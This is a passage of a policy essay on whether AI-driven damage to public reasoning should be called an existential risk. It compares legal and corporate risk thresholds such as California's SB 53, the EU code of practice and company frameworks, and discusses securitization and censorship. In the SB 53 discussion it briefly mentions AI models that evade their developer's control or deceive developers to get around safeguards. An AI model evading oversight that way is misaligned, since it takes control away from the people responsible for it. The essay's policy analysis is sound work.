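When the United Nations drafted the Genocide Convention, it had to choose between a broad definition of genocide and wide support for the treaty. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish lawyer who coined "genocide" in 1944, considered destroying a group's culture central to the crime. The first draft divided genocide into physical, biological and cultural forms, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a legal history of the treaty. A later draft described the cultural form as deliberate acts intended to destroy a group's language, religion or culture.

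In October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to leave cultural genocide out of the Genocide Convention. Denmark's delegate thought a treaty that covered both gas chambers and the closing of libraries would lack a sense of proportion. Other delegates found the idea of cultural genocide vague, or thought it belonged in agreements on human rights. Some governments also feared for their own policies of assimilating minorities. Pakistan's delegate replied that the two crimes belonged together, because physical genocide was only the means to cultural genocide. In December the Byelorussian delegate still wanted the full Assembly to add an article on cultural genocide, and reminded the others that the Nazis had destroyed cultural centres wherever they went (United Nations (1948)).

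The debate over political groups showed the effect on potential allies even more explicitly. The committee first voted to protect these groups, by 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions. The United States had been the main supporter of protecting them, but later asked the committee to reconsider because many states would otherwise refuse to accept the treaty. The committee then voted to exclude them, by 22 to 6 with 12 abstentions.

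Narrowing the treaty seems to have lost it very few votes. The Soviet Union regretted that cultural genocide was left out but voted for the treaty anyway, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously. The treaty now has 154 parties. We can't know how many would have joined a broader one, and narrowing it didn't win everyone over quickly, since the United States did not ratify it until 1988.

The people with the most to lose from the removal of cultural genocide from the Genocide Convention had no vote. The committee kept a ban on a related act, forcibly transferring children from one group to another, but most forced assimilation fell outside the treaty. In 2015 a Canadian commission concluded that the country's residential schools for Indigenous children had been part of a policy of cultural genocide, a term with no legal force under the convention. Counting the allies who remain after such a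 change can miss the losses of people who had no vote.

A narrower label doesn't have to belittle what it excludes. French courts tried people for crimes against humanity, rather than genocide, for their part in the Holocaust, and *Drafting of the Genocide Convention* (2022) notes that nobody complained that this belittled it. People who study epistemic degradation might likewise be content with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk factor" if those terms brought money and attention.

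The supporters of a broad genocide treaty stayed in the coalition in 1948 partly because only one treaty was on offer, and getting half of what they wanted was better than getting nothing. People who care about public reasoning or surveillance at work, however, can easily campaign without the extinction group, and many already do.

### Climate policy with housing and jobs

Some experiments on climate policy suggest that broader proposals attract more support. In a study published in 2020, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes showed Americans packages of climate policies whose contents varied at random. Packages that also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee won more support. These additions presumably gave people who cared little about the climate another reason to support a package, and they could do so without regarding a housing shortage as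 a form of climate change.

Later results are less encouraging. Renae Marshall and colleagues reported in 2024 that combining climate policy with other policies either made no difference to support or reduced it. A broad package can also become associated with one party. Republican support for the Green New Deal, which combined climate action with jobs and welfare, fell sharply within months in 2019 as voters heard more about it. In 2022 Democrats passed a law that combined clean-energy subsidies with measures to lower prescription drug prices. No Republican voted for it, and a Republican Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

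Average support can rise even as a package loses allies it needs. Suppose a package raises support by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 6 among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, average support rises by 2 points, but the package may lose the Republican legislators who would have protected the law after the next election. Campaigners against superintelligence have more to lose than most, because both Bannon and Rice support them. Demanding action on disinformation as well would probably divide these allies quickly, because the American parties disagree bitterly about who spreads it.

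*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the closest thing in AI policy to such a package. It came out of a secret January meeting in New Orleans of about 90 people, including church leaders, union representatives and supporters of both Sanders and Trump (Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026)). Its 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, labels on AI-made content and criminal penalties for some executives. Its endorsers include PauseAI and other groups that campaign on extinction risk, the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, a prominent critic of AI hype.

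The declaration covers much of what a wider label would, but it doesn't call anything an existential risk. One principle is that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is close to a definition of existential catastrophe. Another is that AI should empower its users instead of enfeebling them. None of the 33 principles mentions misinformation.

The declaration has so many principles that it is hard to tell which ones each supporter would fight for. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed it but added that some provisions, including those on liability, would need more work. In a poll for the organisers, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*), which is easy to agree with. The unions' priorities are more specific. At a convention in June, their leaders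 attacked surveillance pricing, "bossware" that monitors employees, and digital replicas of performers (Axios (2026), in *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*). A law against all three would give the unions much of what they want without slowing the development of superintelligence.

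## How laws and company rules turn a label into a threshold

A campaign can leave its terms vague, as "Pacing the Frontier" does, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular company has broken a particular rule. Legislators therefore replace a label with a trigger, a set of conditions under which someone has to act. A workable trigger usually needs a harm that people can observe, a cause that investigators can trace, a size above which the rule applies, and a party responsible for the harm. Epistemic degradation doesn't easily meet any of these requirements.

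### One winter of bad advice

California's SB 53 is a good test case because New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage "catastrophic risk".

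A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
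- evades the control of its developer or user

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two million users that a new vaccine is dangerous, and 60 of those who skip it die of the disease over the winter. That is enough deaths to meet the law's threshold, and the chatbot arguably contributed to them. But they happened one at a time in dozens of towns, and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list. If the chatbot was repeating claims found on ordinary websites, an exclusion for publicly accessible information would probably apply too. So the law doesn't cover false beliefs even when they lead to deaths, let alone a decline in society's ability to correct them.

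| Requirement | What SB 53 uses | Problem for epistemic degradation | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable harm | Deaths, serious injuries and property losses | The damage is to a capacity, not to people or property | Tests of how well people spot false claims, or how long institutions take to correct errors |
| Cause | One of three kinds of act by a model | Many AI systems contribute, along with social media, schools and politicians | The effect of one model in a controlled experiment |
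| Size | More than 50 people or $1 billion in one incident | There is no incident and no natural unit | A limit on change over a fixed period |
| Responsible party | The model's developer | Millions of users and thousands of companies each contribute a little | Duties on every large developer, whoever caused the damage |

Tracing the cause would be difficult even with perfect data. Suppose belief in some false claim rises from 20% to 30% of adults, and researchers prove that AI caused the whole rise. A third of the believers owe their belief to AI, but nobody can say which third. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and for any given believer the chance is one in three. If five companies contributed equally, the chance is one in fifteen for each. SB 53's wording is easier to satisfy, since several things can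 materially contribute to one death. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with an earlier version of New York's bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

A regulator could avoid some of this by testing models one at a time. Suppose a rule covered any model that moved opinion by more than 10 points in a standard conversation. It would cover the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments if the regulator measured opinion right after the conversation, but not if it measured months later. It could also cover a model that was good at talking people out of conspiracy theories.

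Governments regulate other harms that build up slowly. American regulators limit the average concentration of fine particles in the air over a year, so they don't have to work out which factory caused which death. This works because people agree on how to measure the particles. There is no agreed way to measure public reasoning, and officials who built an index of false beliefs would first have to decide which beliefs were false.

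The European Union has come closest to trying to set a legal threshold for epistemic degradation. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce their negative effects on "civic discourse". But the European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. A regulator can establish all three without measuring the quality of discourse. Duties like these are probably the most practical substitute for a threshold, and enforcing them doesn't require calling the underlying harm existential.

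### The definitions side by side

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so epistemic degradation would not qualify, however permanent it was. It might count as a global catastrophic risk, which ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises as the risk of events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. But the act only requires the federal government to assess these risks and plan for them. The assessment RAND published in 2024 covered supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI.

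| Rule | Operative wording | What follows | Does epistemic degradation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (US, 2022) | Events that would "significantly harm" or "set back" civilisation worldwide | Federal assessment and planning | Possibly |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 50 people or $1 billion, "arising from a single incident" | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | No |
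| RAISE Act (New York, in force from January 2027) | The same, with "more than fifty people" | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois, in force from January 2027) | Virtually the same | Similar duties, plus independent audits | No |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU, 2025) | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Developers assess the risk and reduce it to a level they can justify | Only where someone manipulates people |
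| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, proposed 2026) | Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | A ban on systems that have any listed trait | No, but one trait is the capacity to deceive |

The omission of slow harms from the three state laws is closer to one decision than three. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) matches California's definition almost word for word. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the governor had reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace all of it with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of the Californian text. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state's Senate, repeats the definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted wording "virtually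 identical". Illinois was the first state to require outside audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but this added a duty without changing the definition of harm.

These laws also set a much lower bar for "catastrophic" than most researchers do. The top level of harm in the Delphi study starts at a million deaths, about 20,000 times the number in SB 53. The lower number makes sense for a law that mainly requires paperwork and prompt reports. But because the thresholds differ so much, a legislator and a philosopher can agree that AI poses "catastrophic risk" while thinking of very different events.

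The state laws cover deception by a model only when it deceives its own developer. A model that uses deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls may cause a reportable incident, but deceiving a million voters isn't reportable. The laws do protect public knowledge of AI itself, by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, developers may redact trade secrets, and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

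From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk", so anyone who wants to add slower harms to its definition will have to persuade the legislature.

The EU's code is the only one of these rules already in use that names a harm to people's beliefs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

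The code doesn't specify how many people make a large population or how much distortion is too much. Each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and has to justify them. This avoids the need for an agreed measure, but two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

Permanence, which complicated the philosophers' definitions, is only a "contributing" characteristic in the code. The code treats a risk as more serious if it brings lasting changes that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", with permanent changes as the extreme case. Regulators can therefore take epistemic harm seriously without deciding whether later generations would recover.

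The code still covers only part of what worries researchers. Its term "strategic distortion" describes persuasion, but not cognitive offloading or feedback loops, the other two ways Yang and colleagues think AI could damage collective reasoning. No one is manipulating a student who stops working through problems because a good AI tutor is always available. The same is true of the doctors in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whose profession loses its knowledge because the AI's advice is accurate. Signatories must also look for further risks, and the suggested examples include risks to "democratic processes" and from false content. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and cognitive offloading may not qualify because people can also hand over their thinking to fairly mediocre ones.

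### A ban on what a model could do

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does not require proof of harm. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Gradual disempowerment wouldn't meet this definition, because it can happen without any system planning it.

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) names two of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds systems' capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. People who broke the law recklessly or on purpose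 could face up to 20 years in prison.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill punishes what a system could do instead of harm it has done, and that it would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors themselves say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. The deception criterion is probably even easier to meet, because almost any chatbot that can write a convincing letter can write a dishonest one. If "deceive humans" means only being able to deceive them, the criterion excludes very little, and Sartori made the same complaint about the term "groups". Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably means something narrower.

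Banning a capacity before it causes harm is reasonable if there might be no chance to recover from the first harm. Governments ban home-made nuclear weapons without waiting for someone to detonate one, and the sponsors compare their penalties to those for building such a weapon. The argument is weaker for slow epistemic degradation, unless the damage stops people from responding in time.

The bill had the broadest threshold, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). By November, its sponsor, Casar, was talking about a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support.

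### Two companies, opposite decisions

AI companies also set their own thresholds, and in 2025 two of the largest disagreed about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model at the highest of its four risk levels could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated the written arguments of its GPT-4o model "medium", the second-lowest level. If the rating had been "high", OpenAI could not have released the model until safeguards lowered the risk.

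OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. It also said that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk also has to be measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

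The last condition brings the dispute about permanence into a company's rules. Because it is worded with "or", a slow harm can still qualify if nobody could repair it. This gives anyone who thinks AI might permanently ruin collective reasoning an argument for restoring the persuasion category. OpenAI's decision to drop it is defensible on the evidence so far, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. A less charitable reading, which could also be true, is that the company dropped a category in which its models were getting better and might soon have needed new safeguards.

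Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It called the threshold exploratory and gave no figure for "substantially" or "severe".

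OpenAI and Google disagree less in practice than their frameworks suggest. Both signed the EU's code in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation a few months after removing persuasion from its own list. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework weeks after signing. It gave its own research as the reason, but the code may well have contributed. Neither company's threshold would apply to people who simply stop thinking for themselves.

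### A new name for Britain's institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Under its founding document, the institute was to study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as manipulation, biased outputs, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

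Critics saw this as a real loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. But Ian Hogarth, who chaired the renamed institute, said its focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the government mostly dropped work that the institute had promised but was doing little of.

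The broad remit may have made the institute vulnerable, because an institute that had only tested models for weapons and hacking would have had nothing to give up. "Safety" had come to include disputes about speech and bias, which were a political liability by early 2025, when the new American administration was attacking them as censorship. Three days before the institute changed its name, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI must remain free from ideological bias.

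But the American institute was renamed too, even though it had concentrated more on national security. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". The British government also had other motives, including closer relations with Washington and a wish to present AI as a source of economic growth.

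The research was less vulnerable than the label. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, one of the largest studies of AI persuasion so far, was led by researchers at the British institute and came out five months after it was renamed. They could keep studying harm to public reasoning as long as it also looked like a security problem, but bias was harder to present that way. In the United States, the administration's AI plan of July 2025 went further and called for removing references to misinformation from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also called for the government to continue testing advanced models for national security risks. This is better evidence than the British case that when a hostile government cuts back a broad agenda, it removes epistemic harms first.

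### How a pipe bomb became a weapon of mass destruction

In 1948 a United Nations commission on conventional weapons had to say which weapons were outside its remit. It defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Because this condition was demanding, the definition could cover new weapons without its meaning becoming looser, which Sartori would call traveling without stretching.

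American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more loosely. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use one and included any "destructive device" in the definition, which covers grenades, pipe bombs and small rockets. The penalty is up to life in prison, or death if someone dies. Prosecutors used the law against Timothy McVeigh, whose truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, and against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev for the two pressure-cooker bombs that killed three people at the 2013 Boston Marathon. In 2013 they also charged Eric Harroun, a former American soldier, over a rocket-propelled grenade in Syria. He later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. By this definition, Iraq's army had thousands of weapons of mass destruction in 2003, even though American inspectors searched for more than a year after the invasion and did not find the stockpiles cited to justify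 it.

The wide definition seems to have had a modest effect on enforcement, because the acts it covered were mostly serious crimes already. It gave prosecutors another grave charge to bring. For example, McVeigh's jury also convicted him of murder and of destroying a building with explosives.

Courts have sometimes refused to apply a label far beyond its ordinary meaning. After Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty. The victim's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe what Bond did as chemical warfare. A judge might read "existential risk" in a statute just as narrowly if a regulator tried to apply it to misleading advertisements.

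It is unclear whether the wide definition has weakened the term for the public, but it has changed little in international law. The treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit still doesn't ban ordinary explosives. American law also has a second definition, used for preparing the country against attacks, that covers only chemical, biological and radioactive weapons. The analyst Seth Carus, who catalogued the competing definitions for the National Defense University, recommended that the Pentagon keep to one based on the UN's. A wide and a narrow meaning can evidently coexist for decades if each has its own legal text, although headline readers have to guess which one applies.

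In December 2025 President Trump applied the term "weapons of mass destruction" to a slower kind of harm, signing an executive order that designated illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it. The order called the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, had killed nearly 50,000 Americans in 2024, but these people died one at a time, usually after taking a drug that someone had sold for profit. Anyone who calls epistemic degradation existential does something similar, adding up many small harms and giving the total a name that people associate with a single terrible event.

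A president can't rewrite the criminal code, so a prosecutor who charges a dealer under the 1994 law would still have to convince a court that the drug was a weapon. Dealers whose customers die already faced between 20 years and life in prison. Trump's order mainly changed which agencies might get involved. It told the defence secretary and the attorney general to consider whether the armed forces should help, and told the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on weapons proliferation against smugglers. It will be hard to tell whether the order saves lives, because overdose deaths had been falling for about two years before he signed it.

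## What follows when false belief is treated as a threat to survival

President Trump's fentanyl order changed what officials called the drug, and so changed which agencies might fight it. Political scientists call this securitization. Someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the description, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become acceptable. Calling epistemic degradation an existential risk could start the same process. The particular danger is censorship. A government with emergency powers to protect public reasoning can use them against its critics, and a society that silences critics has trouble discovering its mistakes.

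### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. Other scholars were then arguing over human security and which problems should count as threats. Buzan and his co-authors asked instead what happens to a problem once powerful people call it a security threat. Going by the accounts in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) and Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, the process runs roughly like this:

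1. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. It could be a state, an economy, a religious community or the climate.
2. An audience, such as the public or other politicians, accepts that the threat is real and that it calls for unusual measures.
3. The government acts outside the normal rules, for instance by suspending rights.

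The declaration is only a "securitizing move", which fails if the audience rejects it. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance while leaving road deaths to ordinary transport policy.

The theory doesn't address whether a threat is real. Wæver built on the work of the philosopher John L. Austin, who pointed out that some statements, such as wedding vows, change a situation instead of describing it. Wæver and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and bargain. Some critics think this preference goes too far, because a danger like climate change may be serious enough to deserve emergency treatment.

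A philosopher who calls epistemic degradation an existential risk is making a claim about the value of the future and has no emergency powers to ask for, so she hasn't securitized anything. But a minister who repeats her words makes a securitizing move in almost the exact language of securitization theory.

### An emergency power over belief

Suppose a home secretary persuades parliament that AI-made falsehoods threaten the nation's survival, and parliament lets a new office delete false claims without a court order. The office reviews 1,000 disputed claims, 950 of them false and 50 true, and judges 90% of each group correctly. It therefore deletes 855 false claims and 5 true ones.

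More than 99% of what the office deletes is false, so auditors would probably praise it, and the public sees far fewer falsehoods than before. But in the 5 cases where it deleted a truth, officials are wrong and the office has silenced people who could have corrected them. Citizens might hold more accurate beliefs that year while their society became worse at finding its errors, which is what epistemic degradation means. This example assumes an honest office, whereas a dishonest one would first delete whatever embarrassed the government.

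Opinions about what is obviously false can change quickly. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, as the American government ordered a new inquiry into the virus's origin, though nobody had proved the claim. Facebook was acting under its own rules, not an emergency law, but a government office with the same information might well have made the same decision and could have enforced it everywhere.

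It would also be hard to say when such an emergency was over, because gradual epistemic degradation has no obvious end. Anyone who said the government was exaggerating the threat could be accused of adding to it, whereas someone who thinks flood defences are too expensive can't be accused of causing floods.

Some people think the threat is exaggerated. The Future of Free Speech's *EU Democracy Shield Response* (2025) cites studies that found people often overstate how common and influential disinformation is. Mchangama and Kosseff (2026) describe an "elite panic" before the 2024 elections, in which some 2 billion people voted and the predicted democratic disaster did not happen. These critics are free-speech advocates, and they mostly discuss false claims rather than a slow loss of the capacity to correct them. They could be right about false claims and wrong about that loss, but people can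 find out only if they are free to argue about both.

### Laws against falsehood

At least 80 countries passed or amended laws against misinformation between 2010 and 2022, according to *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025). Only 16 did so before 2016, and 75 did so from 2016 onward. Because falsehood was not new in 2016, the researchers attribute the increase to securitization, the treatment of misinformation as a security threat. They think politicians' use of the phrase "fake news", Western influence over security policy, scandals about social media companies, and governments' wish to control information all contributed.

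The table shows how many provisions of each kind these laws contained.

| Type of government | All provisions | Fines | Jail terms | Administrative duties | Removal or forced correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Electoral democracies | 38 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Electoral autocracies | 90 | 32 | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| Closed autocracies | 48 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 10 |

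Jail terms and fines make up about 71% of the provisions, and autocracies passed about three quarters of them. The world had roughly as many liberal democracies as closed autocracies in 2022, but liberal democracies passed 10 provisions and closed autocracies passed 48. Autocracies often punished journalists and ordinary users, whereas liberal democracies mainly targeted company executives and people who knowingly interfered in politics for a foreign government.

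This is decent evidence that a government's institutions matter more than how it describes the threat. Many of the autocracies presumably wanted to control information anyway, and "fake news" gave them a respectable reason. The argument about securitization also has a weakness. Bradshaw and colleagues count any new misinformation law as an extraordinary measure, but debating and passing a bill is fairly ordinary politics for a parliament.

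The European Union's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik is closer to the process that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. The EU imposed it on 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, and called the broadcasters' propaganda "a significant and direct threat" to public order and security. Independent national authorities normally oversee broadcasters in Europe, but *Countering misinformation in the EU* (Vériter, 2025) draws on twenty interviews to show how the Baltic states and the European Commission pushed the ban through under crisis procedures. They had been building the case against disinformation for years. The word "disinformation" does not appear in the EU's 2003 security strategy but appears eleven times in the 2022 one.

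So a group of democracies can restrict speech within days once they agree that it threatens their security. But the ban was still subject to review by the courts. RT's French branch challenged it, and the judges upheld it that July. The ban also applied to two outlets run by a government at war, which is very different from deleting citizens' posts.

Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Democracy's missing infrastructure* offers a less sinister explanation of why the EU chose a security measure. Member states mostly control elections, civic education and the media, so security was the only area where the EU could reliably act. The EU can ban a broadcaster quickly, but a ban doesn't teach people to judge sources.

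### Securing humanity instead of a country

The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that existential risk researchers should use the language of security but change what is being protected. In *Existential Security* (2020), he warned that national security thinking could make the largest dangers worse. For example, a country that builds more nuclear weapons may feel safer while raising the danger to everyone. He proposed a framework called existential security, which would protect humankind as a whole and plan across generations. Its main methods would include mutual restraint between states and greater resilience. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies this framework to nuclear weapons.

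Sears limited the framework to dangers of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation. A decline in public reasoning would qualify only if it could lead to harm on that scale. The response he proposed was restraint between states, which is a poor description of censorship. His proposal therefore offers little support to a government that wants to police belief.

In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that people can so easily use the language of security without thinking in national terms. They ask who would speak for humanity, given how often powerful states have used violence in the name of civilisation. They fear that existential security would in practice be the work of "a global security elite". As a warning, they cite Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", which discusses worldwide surveillance as protection against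 technologies that might let a few people destroy civilisation.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, so people can usually tell when it has passed. A risk may be distant, and a government can claim to reduce it by controlling anything that might one day contribute to harm. When the risk is to public reasoning, that could include textbooks, search engines and private messages. Calling epistemic degradation a risk factor instead of an existential risk wouldn't remove this problem, because a risk factor is the kind of background condition that Hobson and Corry have in mind.

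They don't reject emergency action altogether. They leave open whether existential security would lead to collective measures the world needs or weaken what normal politics there is.

### Problems without an enemy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney objected to similar borrowing in 1990, when environmentalists were starting to call pollution a threat to national security. In a shorter version of his article, *Environment and Security* (1991), he argued that environmental damage has little in common with war. Disease and old age kill people too, but they are not security threats. Pollution either spreads regardless of borders, or its perpetrators and victims live in the same country. It is mostly an unintended side effect of other activities. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, whereas repairing the environment means changing how nearly everyone builds, farms and gets rid of waste.

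He also doubted that the urgency would last. A mobilised public soon loses patience, and crash programmes are often bad, as he thought the American response to the 1970s energy crisis had shown. Worse, people who think in terms of national security look for an enemy, so Americans might become angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about deforestation at home.

Some epistemic degradation happens without an enemy, as when doctors study less or programmers share fewer answers once they have AI. Foreign propaganda, by contrast, is deliberate and comes from identifiable states, so security thinking fits it fairly well. A government that adopts this thinking will probably spend its effort on propaganda, and may pay little attention to the AI tools in its own schools.

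The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarises a related view from Marc Levy, another political scientist. He thought the American response to the ozone hole in the late 1980s may have worked so well partly because people saw ozone loss as a health problem caused by chemicals, not as a security threat. Treating it as a security threat might have drawn more attention to the costs of acting.

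### Epistemic security without emergency powers

Talk of security does not always lead to calls for emergency powers. The British researcher Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues have written about "epistemic security" since 2020, and an ordinary legislature could pass or fund nearly all of their proposals.

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes that produce and spread reliable information. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), Seger, Avin and colleagues worked through imaginary crises to see where those processes might fail, and warned that narrow fixes could do more harm than good. In *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), the British think tank Demos asks the government to study the threats, make someone clearly responsible for addressing them, support the news media and protect election candidates. It also asks for limits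 on political advertising, which restrict speech but have long existed in British broadcasting. The report's subtitle includes the phrase "democratic emergency", although the requests themselves are fairly modest.

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) is the latest stage of this work. For this project, Demos and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts to study four imaginary crises. In one, hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated stories about British banks. Small but real thefts then make a cover-up seem plausible, deepfakes of trusted financial figures spread the panic, and customers rush to withdraw their money. Part of this happened on a small scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

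Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, lists seven areas for action that came up in all four crises:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to verify where content and data came from
- cybersecurity
- the management of risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government planning for failures of information

Most of these measures would give the public more information or make it easier to check. Seger partly blames slow official reporting for the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, because rumours spread in the absence of official information. The obvious remedy is for officials to publish sooner, which takes no power away from anyone.

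Crisis protocols are the measure most likely to turn into emergency powers. In February 2026, CETaS called for severity thresholds to determine when the British government should escalate its response to an AI information threat, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). A threshold could stop officials from treating every rumour as a crisis, but it could also give them a new kind of emergency to declare. Its effect depends largely on who decides that it has been met, what they may then do, and when their authority expires.

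The EU's Digital Services Act shows one way to limit such a power. In a serious crisis, the Commission can require the largest platforms to act, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The measures last up to three months and can be extended once for the same length, and each company chooses how to comply.

Calling epistemic degradation "existential" doesn't commit anyone to censorship, and governments have passed harsh speech laws without using the label. But the label could make such laws easier to defend. If the damage to public reasoning would be permanent, a minister can argue that waiting for a court is reckless and that almost any temporary loss of liberty is justified. This argument depends on the damage being permanent, which is the part of the case with the least evidence. Speakers who use the label could reduce this danger by also stating which remedies it doesn't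 justify.

### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council discussed AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a disease as a threat to peace and security. In July it warned in Resolution 1308 that the pandemic could endanger stability if left unchecked. The resolution's measures were mild, mostly training for peacekeepers and voluntary, confidential testing.

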